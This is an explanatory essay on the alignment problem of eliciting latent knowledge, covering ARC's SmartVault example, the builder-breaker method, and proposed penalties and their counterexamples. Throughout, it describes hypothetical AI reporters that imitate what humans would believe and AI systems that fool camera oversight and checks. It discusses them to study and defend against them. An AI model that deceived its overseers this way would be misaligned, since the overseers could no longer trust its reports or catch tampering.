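# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: Is Progress Limited by Ideas or by Experiments?

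## What is latent knowledge, and what would it mean for research on it to be limited by ideas or experiments?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to answer a question truthfully when the system knows the answer and the people overseeing it may not. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. "Latent" means hidden from the person who asks. The knowledge is in the system's internal computation but does not reliably appear in its output.

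Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example. Someone asks a language model what happens if you break a mirror, and the model replies that you get seven years of bad luck. If the person then asks whether that is really true, the model may well reply that it is a superstition. The model had this information all along, but its developers trained it to continue text the way text usually continues, and sentences about broken mirrors usually continue with bad luck.

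Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the standard statement of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. ARC worked on the problem theoretically, proposing training methods and looking for a plausible case in which each would fail. Other researchers measured what they could extract from existing language models. Whether the problem now needs more thinking or more testing depends a good deal on how one defines it, so it helps to begin with the story ARC used to pose it.

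### The SmartVault

A diamond sits in a building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system is built around a *predictor*, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage by how good it looks, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage the second model rates highly.

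If one of those sequences ends with the diamond gone and a convincing fake in its place, the predicted footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal, so people rate it highly and the plan goes ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's version, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. Nothing in the system has to be hostile for this to happen, because the search selects for footage that people rate highly, and they rate footage of a good fake as highly as footage of the real diamond.

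Yet in a fairly ordinary sense the predictor knows about the swap. It correctly predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after someone took the real one. If nothing in its computation had represented the fake, it would have predicted an empty pedestal.

The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because the search would then favour plans that look right on every camera, and a capable enough system might find one that fools them all. They would rather use what the predictor knows, so they add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. If the owner asks whether the diamond would still be on the pedestal and the reporter answers "no", the owner can drop the plan without understanding how the swap would have worked.

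### Two reporters with the same score

All of this depends on training the reporter to be honest. Most people would first try the *baseline method*. Trainers collect scenarios simple enough for humans to be sure what happened, for instance ones in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy. Humans answer questions about these scenarios, and the trainers adjust the reporter until its answers match. They hope it will then also answer honestly about scenarios no human can judge. Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is going on, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that information into words.

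The difficulty is that two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* gives the answer that the predictor's internal state implies is true. Suppose the predictor tracks what lies at every position in space, while the owner thinks in terms of "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". A direct translator would find the diamond's position and convert it into the owner's terms. The *human simulator* ignores nearly all of the predictor's internal state. It works out what a human would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted footage, and gives that as its answer.

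The table shows how each reporter answers the question "Is the real diamond on the pedestal?" in four cases.

| What happens in the vault | What a human believes after watching | Direct translator | Human simulator | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond stays, and a swap would have been detectable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake diamond, detectable swap | No | No | No | Yes |
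| Real diamond stays, but a swap would have been undetectable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fake diamond, undetectable swap | Yes | **No** | **Yes** | No |

The two reporters give the same answers on the training cases, so they have the same *loss*, the measure of a model's error that training tries to reduce. They differ only on the undetectable swap. A person who sees only the footage cannot tell that case from one in which the real diamond stayed in place, so they would not know how to label it.

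Labelling errors make things worse. Suppose the training set holds 10,000 scenarios, and in 20 of them a fake fooled the human labeller. The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, while the human simulator matches all 10,000 because it reproduces the labeller's mistakes, so training will favour the simulator. With perfect labels, the two fit the data equally well, and it is unclear which one gradient descent (the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network to lower its loss) would produce.

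Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They draw the training set-up as a graph in which arrows show what influences what. No arrow can run from a fact the trainers do not observe to the reward, because trainers cannot make the reward depend directly on such a fact. They count an answer as honest if it is the value the system itself considers most probable, given what it has observed. They use the broader term "evaluation simulator" for the human simulator, because something other than a person may check the answers.

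They prove two results about it. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn, then every system that performs optimally by the training objective under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. Their example is a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the data fit both "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would decide", which give different answers when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

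The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training cannot guarantee honesty if it judges only behaviour and has no preference among equally capable systems. It does not address how often honesty would emerge anyway. Real training does favour some networks over others with equal scores, and only experiments on the baseline method can measure whether it favours honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This excludes *ontology mismatch*, in which the predictor's concepts do not line up with human ones. ARC regarded learning to map between the two as the core difficulty when it announced its report in *ARC's first technical report*.

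### Questions with a plain answer

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a network to "know" something. They don't need to because they consider only *narrow* ELK, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what happened. An answer counts as a failure in this version only if it is plainly wrong, the model understands the question, and the model knows better. The clearest sign that the model knows better is correctly predicting the visible consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

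One of their examples is a chair. An AI might represent the world as shifting physical fields, with no single object that corresponds to "the chair". If the owner asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago, and nobody has touched it, the AI should still answer yes. If somebody swapped the chair for a matching one, it would be plainly wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. They would not count a bad answer about miasma, the "bad air" that people once blamed for disease, because the human concept is too muddled for any answer to be clearly right.

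Even with this restriction, Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If people can find out whether they are actually safe or only look safe on camera, they can leave the harder questions about what they want until later, when they know more.

### Activations and probes

Experimenters mostly work with language models, where the counterpart of the predictor's internal state is the model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A single word may produce thousands of activations at each of the network's many layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives one of two verdicts depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. To build a truth probe,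 researchers usually feed the model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations and fit the weights to separate the two groups. The probe can then classify a new statement as true or false without using the model's own answer.

There is good evidence that activations can hold more knowledge than a model's answers show. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and scored the candidates both from the probabilities the model assigns to words and with a linear probe on its activations. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scored higher. By that measure, the probe found more knowledge than any word-probability method. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, though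 it was 57 per cent for Google's Gemma and only 14 per cent for Meta's Llama. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

So latent knowledge exists and people can measure it. But the researchers used questions with known answers, which they needed to train the probe. A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and the ambiguity in the vault example applies to it too. If humans judge every training statement correctly, the probe may be detecting either what is true or what people would call true. High accuracy on more statements of the same kind does not show which.

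### Worst case and average case

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how strong a guarantee one wants. *Worst-case ELK* is the problem of finding a training method that has no plausible failure, however the predictor works internally. The method must also add little to the resources needed to train and run the model. One *counterexample* is enough to reject a proposal. A counterexample describes a plausible case in which the method produces a reporter that answers wrongly even though the model's latent knowledge includes the right answer. Nobody has to build such a model or show that it is likely.

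That is an unusual standard for engineering, and Christiano and colleagues defend it on two grounds. They fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. They also argue that the high standard makes research faster, because researchers can check many proposals on paper in the time it takes to implement one. The second argument depends on how well researchers can judge what is "plausible" without experiments to test their judgement.

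*Average-case ELK* is the problem of finding a method that only has to work on the models people actually build. If those models happen to represent truth in some simple and regular way, the method may rely on that regularity, even if someone could imagine a network without it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) says the difficulty lies mainly in finding patterns in the activations that still hold for questions whose answers people cannot verify. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since used "average case" in a different sense. In its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the term refers to estimates of a network's behaviour that are accurate on average over networks with random weights, which has little to do with getting honest answers from a deployed model.

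### The next unit of effort

Research on ELK is *idea-limited* if more experiments would add little until someone has a new idea, and *experiment-limited* if existing ideas still need testing and more tests would bring progress. Both terms describe what further work would achieve now, not whether ideas or experiments have mattered more so far or whether the final solution will need both.

Each claim can be tested, at least in thought. If doubling the computing power, engineers' time and access to models would hardly change progress while the stock of ideas stayed fixed, the research is not limited by experiments. It is limited by ideas if progress would jump when the supply of good ideas doubled and the experiments stayed fixed.

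Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use economics to make this precise. They model AI research as having two inputs, thinking and computing power for experiments, and ask how well one can replace the other. If the inputs are *substitutes*, a researcher short of computing power can make up for it by designing experiments more carefully. If they are *complements*, the scarcer input limits progress.

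In one formula from their family, for example, output is twice the product of the two inputs divided by their sum. A field with 1 unit of ideas and 9 of experiments then has an output of 1.8. Doubling the experiments raises that to about 1.9, a gain of 5 per cent, while doubling the ideas raises it to about 3.3, a gain of 82 per cent. The gains would be reversed if the starting amounts were, so the same field can be limited by ideas one year and by experiments a few years later, as the amounts change.

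No one has estimated these quantities for ELK, and the attempt to do so for AI research in general suggests it would be hard. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from four companies. They found that thinking and experiments were strong substitutes when they measured raw computing power, but almost perfect complements when they measured the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. More than a year later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still treats strong complementarity as a possibility. For ELK, the evidence has to come from the record of particular methods and tests.

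The test holds ideas fixed, so it understates the value of experiments, which also prompt new ideas. Progress may also be limited by the difficulty of checking proposals, rather than by ideas or experiments. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal proof from "conceptual" research that they cannot check in those ways. A field where checking is hard could have plenty of proposals and computing power and still not know which proposals are right.

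People disagree about what holds back alignment research as a whole. The essay *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* states the idea-limited view in its title, then reviews several insights that alignment researchers have proposed and finds them unconvincing. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes a different explanation, that the field is short of capable researchers and that smarter AI will therefore speed it up.

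Whether ELK is limited by ideas or by experiments may depend on the version of the problem. Suppose a team tries a training method on a thousand language models and gets a direct translator every time. Worst-case ELK would still be open, because it also covers predictors that nobody has built, and one good counterexample would show that the method fails despite the thousand successes. The worst-case version therefore leans towards being limited by ideas, almost by definition. ARC planned to run experiments mainly later, once a method seemed to work on paper and was "ready to start being tested in practice".

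For average-case ELK, a thousand successful experiments would be most of the evidence one could want that a method works, and a counterexample involving a network that no one will ever train would hardly matter. But progress on average-case ELK could still be limited by ideas. If every known method had already failed on current models for the same reason, another thousand runs would only confirm the failure, and researchers would need a new idea to make progress.

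## How does ARC test a proposal on paper?

ARC tests a proposal by playing a game with two roles. A *builder* proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a *breaker* looks for a situation in which that training would produce a dishonest one. One person can play both roles, and nobody trains a network at any point. Christiano and colleagues divide each round into five steps. In the case of the baseline method from the SmartVault story, they go like this:

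1. The builder proposes a training method. Humans answer questions about scenarios they fully understand, and the reporter learns to match their answers.
2. The breaker describes a *test case*, a hypothetical world in which the method might fail. The description covers how the predictor works inside and how the humans arrive at their answers.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the method ought to produce in that world, which here is the direct translator.
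4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, which here is the human simulator.
5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's story is implausible. The builder can ask for more detail, look for contradictions, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder succeeds at step five, the breaker has to find another test case. If not, the builder needs a new method, although in practice the builder often gets to revise the description of the good reporter first.

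Proposals usually start vague. For example, "only label the cases people are sure about" could describe many different training methods, and the breaker first looks for one counterexample that defeats them all. If that is too hard, the builder has to fill in details, which give the breaker more to attack. Both sides can argue informally, much as a mathematician skips routine steps in a proof, as long as they could supply the missing steps if asked. If nobody can make a counterexample precise, the players take it as a sign that they have relied too much on intuition.

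Christiano had described much the same procedure earlier that year in *My research methodology* (2021), where one commenter pointed out its logical form. The builder wants to show that there exists a method that works in every plausible world. Searching for one directly is hard, so the players split the search in two. They look for a world in which the current method fails, add that world to a list, and then look for a method that works in every world on the list. Computer scientists use the same loop to generate programs automatically. Their software can sometimes prove that no failing input remains, whereas ARC has to rely on people who have searched hard and found nothing.

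### How plausible a story has to be

Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it could not happen, which builders occasionally do. One of his own stories involved an AI that predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom and reading the video data off the simulated computer. The story contradicts itself, because the computer that runs the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. But an AI could still model the world in less than atomic detail and in a way unfamiliar to people. This version causes the same trouble without the contradiction.

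A story can be exotic and still count, as a later example shows. Some people had suggested that when an AI secretly tampers with a camera, its actions will closely resemble other sequences of actions that tamper with the camera visibly, so overseers could look for those sequences. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano replied with an AI that first installs a device on itself. The device cuts the power to the AI's motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. If any of those actions is changed, the AI stops, so no similar sequence tampers with the camera visibly. Christiano also gave a more realistic version, in which chaotic surroundings mean that changing one early action requires many different actions later. He claimed only that such failures are possible, and left it to the builder to show that they are not.

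This rule lets ARC reject a method quickly, but a rejection doesn't show how often the method would fail in practice, because a method loses the game whether it fails in one bizarre world or in almost all worlds.

### What the breaker has to show

The breaker's world can be strange, but the failure in it must be obvious. It must meet narrow ELK's three conditions: the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows the answer is wrong.

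A model understands a question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. If it can predict what people would say about "diamond" and "still in the room" in all sorts of imagined situations, a wrong answer about whether the diamond is still in the room can't be blamed on misunderstanding the question.

An answer is unambiguously wrong only if the situation is a central example of the thing in question. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off has clearly stolen it. If someone instead replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, people could argue about whether it was still the same diamond, so the breaker may not rely on that case.

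It is harder to say when a model knows that its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues do not expect a formal definition of knowledge until someone has solved the problem, so they go by a list of signs instead. Suppose the reporter answers that the diamond is on the pedestal, when in fact it is gone. The case that the model knew better is strong if:

- the diamond's absence has effects that instruments could record and that people roughly understand;
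- something in the model's computation reliably tracks whether the diamond is there;
- the model predicts better because of that tracking;
- its output in this particular case fits a world without the diamond much better than a world with it.

These signs do not define what it means for a model to know something. A model might show all of them and still, intuitively, not really know, and if the builder argues this, people have to judge. Christiano and colleagues call this unsatisfying, but they say that every method they had examined failed in a way that left little room for dispute about what the model knew. That is a fair defence while the failures are so clear. It would no longer hold once someone found a method whose only failures were debatable, though Christiano and colleagues would regard finding one as major progress.

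### The Bayes-net test case

To describe a bad reporter, the breaker has to say how the predictor works. The standard assumption is that it uses a *Bayes net*, a set of variables, or "nodes", joined by arrows that show which variables depend directly on which. For each node, the net gives the probability of every possible value, given the values of the nodes pointing to it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete set of values for the nodes. *Inference* means fixing the nodes that have been observed and working out the probabilities of the rest.

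The humans who label the training data use a Bayes net too. Suppose the vault's owner has a tiny one with three nodes: whether a thief takes the diamond, whether the thief leaves a convincing fake, and whether the camera shows a diamond. The probability of any combination is

P(theft) × P(fake, given theft or no theft) × P(footage, given the other two).

Say the owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of theft and that in one theft in a hundred the thief leaves a convincing fake. The camera shows a diamond if there was no theft (probability 0.9) or if a thief left a convincing fake (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). If the owner sees a diamond on camera, the probability that the real one was stolen is 0.001 / 0.901, or about one in 900, so the owner concludes that the diamond is safe.

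The predictor's net is much larger, with nodes for anything from the diamond's location to the voltage on a wire. It fixes the nodes for the actions and the first part of the footage, then infers the rest, including the second part of the footage. If it predicts a diamond on screen because these actions will put a fake on the pedestal, the fake must appear somewhere in the probabilities it computed to make that prediction. The direct translator calculates the owner's "theft" node from the predictor's nodes and reports that the diamond is gone. The human simulator runs the owner's inference on only the actions and the footage, and reports that the diamond is safe, with odds of about 900 to one.

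Christiano and colleagues also worked through a version detailed enough to write as short programs. They set it in mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The humans in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they explain the changing counts with a short list of objects, such as one that has size five and moves diagonally. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid. If someone asks whether an object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there. The human simulator converts each history into counts and works out which objects a human would infer from them. The two reporters can still give different answers, even though nobody in this version has to interpret a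 word like "diamond".

A worst-case method must work even on a predictor that uses a Bayes net, because such a predictor is logically and physically possible, however unlikely. Some may object that neither neural networks nor people reason this way, and Christiano and colleagues agree that any real predictor will be much messier. But they expect real networks to do something similar to this kind of inference some of the time, along with much else, and they found similar counterexamples in the other simple cases they tried.

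ARC's researchers doubt that the messiness of a real network would make the problem easier. Christiano writes in *My research methodology* that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have *some* part that is easy to read, but less likely to be easy to read in *every* part. Messiness might only delay a method's failure. A method that fails once a Bayes net has a billion parameters might work until a real network has a trillion, because most of the real network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

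This is a good answer for the worst-case version of ELK, but it is less convincing as a guide to the networks people actually train, which may have regularities that a method could use. ARC acknowledges in *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* that its approach may completely miss strategies that depend on the structure of realistic models.

### A human operator labels their own tricks

The baseline method failed because all its labels came from people watching the footage, so a reporter could get a perfect score by imitating them. A natural repair is to get labels from someone who knows more than those people. Christiano and colleagues try three ways to do this, each meant to rule out the bad reporter that made the previous method fail.

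ARC begins with a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a human could discover. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checking for tampering thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and decides that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the same answer. It loses points because the operator has labeled the camera as tampered with, while the direct translator answers correctly.

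The breaker responds with a better simulator. An observer could still follow the operator's trick if somebody explained it, so the reporter can simulate an observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. In terms of Bayes nets, the reporter keeps the human's variables but does more thorough inference on them than any real person would. Exact inference in a large net can take an impossible amount of computation, so the reporter does it as well as it can.

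This imperfect reporter will miss some tricks, but that does not help the builder, because no training example gives the direct translator an advantage. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal despite the trick, it must have detected the vulnerability, and the reporter can detect it too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator also answers wrongly.

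The difference appears only after training, when a more capable AI runs the vault. That AI might, for instance, corrupt the computer's memory by exploiting conditions that look harmless to a human but affect transistors through physics that no human understands. This vulnerability is not one of the hundred that the simulated observer checks, so more patient checking would not find it.

### AI assistants extend human understanding

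If the problem is that humans don't know enough physics, perhaps AI can teach them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments, and imagine AI assistants that speed this up. With their help, a human operator could learn about the transistors, use the trick in training and label it correctly. A reporter that simulates people without this new knowledge would get these examples wrong.

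The assistants might be dishonest themselves, and researchers have proposed ways to prevent this. One proposal is *debate*, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Another is *amplification*, in which a human answers a hard question with help from AI systems that work on parts of it. Both are meant to divide a task into pieces small enough for a human to check. Nobody knew whether they would work, but Christiano and colleagues assume that they do, because they want to know whether ELK would still be a problem if everything else went well.

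ARC thinks the bad reporter would still pass training, because the humans have limited computing power to learn with. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, while the humans get theirs from hypotheses, experiments and explanations. There is no particular reason to expect these two processes to learn the same things with the same amount of computing power. For example, training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computing power than training a system that could explain *why* a protein folds as it does. A worst-case method is allowed to add only a little to the computing power used to train the predictor, so the humans might reach that limit before they have learned everything the predictor knows. The bad reporter then simulates a human with the best understanding possible within the limit.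 It answers every training question correctly and misses any tampering that the humans would need the missing knowledge to recognize.

The builder could still win this round by showing that people and their assistants can use similar resources to learn whatever gradient descent learns. Christiano and colleagues would allow that argument, but they did not see how anyone could make it. How many more resources it takes to explain something than to predict it is largely an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between proteins and camera software. The breaker wins this round without measuring anything, because the rules count a possibility against the builder until someone shows it can't happen.

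### Humans adopt the best available model

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, humans might use it to improve their own understanding. *Imitative generalization* does this by searching through possible changes to the human's Bayes net. For each change, a trained model forecasts what an AI-assisted human would predict after adopting it. The search selects the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes the human considers improbable. A human then uses the improved net to operate the vault and label what happens.

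The search can use as much computing power as it took to train the predictor, so the builder hopes it will find the best model possible with that much computation. The assistants could offer only the best model that science could find, so the operator could use tricks beyond any science the humans had the resources to do. A reporter limited to that science would label those tricks wrongly.

Christiano and colleagues consider this even more speculative than the AI assistants, but they again assume that it works. The breaker can still answer with ontology mismatch. The builder needs the new net to add something about transistors while leaving nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the search selects for good predictions of the footage, and the net that predicts footage best may have no node for diamonds. It might also keep a node with that name but change what the node stands for,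 which is just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. A person using such a net could forecast every pixel of the video and label what the camera shows, yet have no idea whether the diamond was still in the room.

### How far apart the concepts could be

The standard example of ontology mismatch is an AI that thinks about atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues use this example because it is easy to reason about, but they doubt that it will happen. An AI might also think at a higher level than people do. For example, it could forecast the course of a society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes.

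ARC's researchers worry most about a mismatch too messy for either description, in which the model's internal steps are useful but do not correspond to anything a person would call a concept. In 2021, language models contained some structures that researchers recognised and many that they did not. ARC's researchers thought these models might use mostly human concepts that nobody had found yet, but also that models might become harder to understand as they became more capable than people. They do not have to decide which is more likely, because their approach considers the worst case.

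The mismatch doesn't prove that ELK is impossible, either. Christiano and colleagues offer an analogy in which aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, a computer to run it on, and a viewer that shows us walking around. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules unaided, but with the running code they might match its parts to everyday objects within a few years. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. If people could reliably recognise it, they might be able to train a reporter to find it.

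A worst-case method cannot rely on people probably recognising the right match. Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how people would recognise it for any Bayes net, but they did not have one. Simply searching for a match whose answers look right to people may produce the human simulator again.

ARC concluded that better training data would not solve worst-case ELK on its own. It turned to penalizing the reporter, for example for complexity, in the hope that training would produce the direct translator even when both reporters gave the same answers. ARC called the remaining puzzle *ontology identification*, a term from earlier alignment research, and used it for the special case in which the predictor only does inference in an unfamiliar model and the task is to match that model with the human one. Real predictors might also learn or plan while they run, which could be harder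 still. ARC could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

### Two ways for the game to end

Christiano would count either of two outcomes as a success. In one, someone describes a training method precisely enough to program it, and nobody can come up with a plausible story in which it fails. In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding such a method for alignment as a whole at 25 to 50 per cent. At best, researchers would have convincing arguments for the method's safety, but no proof, and some years of failed attempts to break it. They would then build it and see how it behaved.

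In the other ending, the separate failure stories turn out to be versions of one hard case that seems to defeat every method. People would then have some idea why the problem may be unsolvable in the worst case and which extra assumptions about real AI systems a working method would need. For ELK, Christiano and colleagues say the hard case should also weaken the intuition that a solution ought to exist.

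People have to judge when either ending has arrived, and they have less to go on than theorists usually do. A computer scientist who thinks an algorithm will be slow on a certain kind of network can write down one such network completely and check, but nobody can write down a whole world. Christiano accepts that this is a real difference, but points out that modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret. Exact definitions came later, including *semantic security*, which roughly means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. The comparison is encouraging only if someone eventually finds definitions that make the arguments about ELK checkable.

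Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how to tell when a failure story is convincing enough to give up on a method. Shah worried that someone could object to any proposal with the very general story that nobody can fully control what a network learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. Christiano answered that a story must also explain what the model learned and why this leads to disaster. He asks for more detail a limited number of times, then accepts the story if it is still coherent. He agreed that this "involves discretion". Shah liked the method but did not expect to be able to reproduce Christiano's intuitions, so the two might well disagree about whether the same story defeats a proposal.

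## How far did the search for a method without counterexamples get?

When better data failed, ARC left the training questions as they were and changed what training minimizes. Christiano and colleagues added a penalty, which machine-learning researchers call a *regularizer*, to the reporter's loss:

total loss = loss on the training questions + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. With error-free labels, the direct translator and the human simulator do equally well on the training questions, so training should produce whichever has the smaller penalty. Changing λ doesn't change which one that is. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is smaller for the translator in every plausible world.

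### Length and running time

One obvious approach is to penalize the reporter's complexity, which is roughly the length of its shortest description. A human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how its concepts affect one another, while a translator only needs a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. If the predictor is fairly small, those rules may be much shorter than the human model.

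But the rules can get longer as the predictor grows, while the human model stays the same. To use invented numbers, suppose a human simulator takes 10,000 lines of code for any predictor. People use 100 concepts, and the rule for finding each one takes 10 lines, plus one line for every 10,000 nodes in the predictor's Bayes net.

| Nodes in the predictor (invented) | Translator, lines | Human simulator, lines | Smaller penalty |
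|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | Translator |
| 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Tie |
| 10,000,000 | 101,000 | 10,000 | Human simulator |

The builder might train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator then needs only one rule, while the simulator still needs the whole human model. In the invented example, the two now tie at about 100 million nodes instead of 900,000, and beyond that the simulator has the advantage again.

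Christiano and colleagues use their Game of Life world to show why the rules might grow. To find an object, the translator must contain the object's exact pattern of cells, so its length rises in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator only needs a description of how objects behave, which gets shorter relative to the patterns as they get bigger. They also imagine a predictor that models the world as molecules, then atoms, then fields, with each layer adding to the work of counting the people in a room. They admit this example is unrealistic and could not go on forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. But they think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translating from existing neural networks might already be complicated.

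A penalty on running time does better. The simulator has to work through the human Bayes net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already worked out. The translator can still be slow when the predictor is large, since in a predictor with ten trillion nodes almost any answer might depend on a great many of them. But the simulator may get slower too. The simulator that ARC's attempts at better data failed to rule out does the best inference it can, and a hard question could require a lot of inference. The time the translator saves by reusing the predictor's inference may increase with the predictor's size.

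The breaker answers that the training questions may not be hard enough for this to matter. Some questions are too hard for both reporters. If a message in the vault is encrypted, neither can recover the text, so asking about it doesn't distinguish them. The builder would need questions that take a lot of work to answer from the footage but little work to look up in the predictor, and that leave the simulator no shortcut. Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to produce such questions, but they couldn't rule them out. They thought this approach was much more promising than the earlier ones and left it open.

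### Late stages of the predictor

The two reporters also read different parts of the predictor. The simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, while the translator needs information about what happened to the diamond, which the predictor usually has to work out first. So the builder can penalize the reporter for all the computation that goes into the activations it reads. The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could redo the predictor's work from the raw inputs without penalty.

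Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "no diamond" as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. The simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a human will believe.

The order reverses if the thief first rigs the camera to show a diamond whatever happens, and will take the real one only if nobody can find out. At that point, the predictor's computation can already establish that a human will think the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will go through with the theft. A reporter could stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that a human will believe so. It would often finish earlier than the translator and so receive a smaller penalty. This shortcut never produces a wrong answer in training,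 where human beliefs are true, but in the rigged vault it reports that the diamond is safe before the theft has taken place.

Another penalty counts how many different predictors a reporter would work with. A translator is specific to one predictor, so rearranging that predictor's nodes makes its answers meaningless. A human simulator reads only the footage and works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way, so the penalty should fall on the simulator. The breaker responds with a simulator that contains a description of the intended predictor and gives nonsense answers whenever it finds a different one, so it works with exactly one predictor and gets the best possible score. The description adds little to the simulator if the predictor is huge but simple to describe, as a simulation built from a few physical laws would be.

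### Checking answers against each other

A human simulator works out a convincing answer to each input separately, and nothing forces those answers to be consistent. Comparing many of them might reveal patterns that an honest reporter would not produce. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A verifier can check far more by questioning two provers separately than by questioning one, because the two must give consistent answers without hearing each other's questions.

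In their example, some plans for running the vault share an innocent-looking feature, such as reading one place in memory repeatedly. The predictor has learned that this helps to corrupt the camera. For plans with the feature, it gives a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance that the vault stops the thief. A human who doesn't know about memory corruption puts both chances at 1 per cent. The diamond looks safe on camera if either thing happens, so the predictor puts the chance of that at about 50 per cent and the human puts it at about 2 per cent.

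The simulator combines the predictor's footage with the human's explanation of it. The diamond looks safe in half of all cases, and in those the human finds tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The simulator therefore reports each in about 25 per cent of all cases. It reports both together in well under 1 per cent, because either one is enough to explain the footage. If the two events were independent, they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases, a successful defence in 1 per cent and both in about 0.5 per cent, which is what independence predicts. Trainers could penalize a reporter whose answers combine the two events far less often than independence predicts.

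A bad reporter can pass this test by starting from the simulator's answers, looking for such patterns and altering the answers to cancel them. To do this, it needs information about where the human model goes wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find these errors would be slow, but a much smaller model might reveal the same ones. In ARC's illustration, this intermediate model is twice the size of the human model, and the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model. The altered answers might even score better than the translator's, because the bad reporter can push the correlations further in the direction that raises the score.

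Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. If consistency alone were enough to establish the truth, people would not need to prefer simple theories over complicated ones that fit the same facts. But they call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would make honesty much cheaper than cheating. (Contrast-consistent search later used a far simpler check in a real probe, where consistency did not guarantee that the probe had found truth.)

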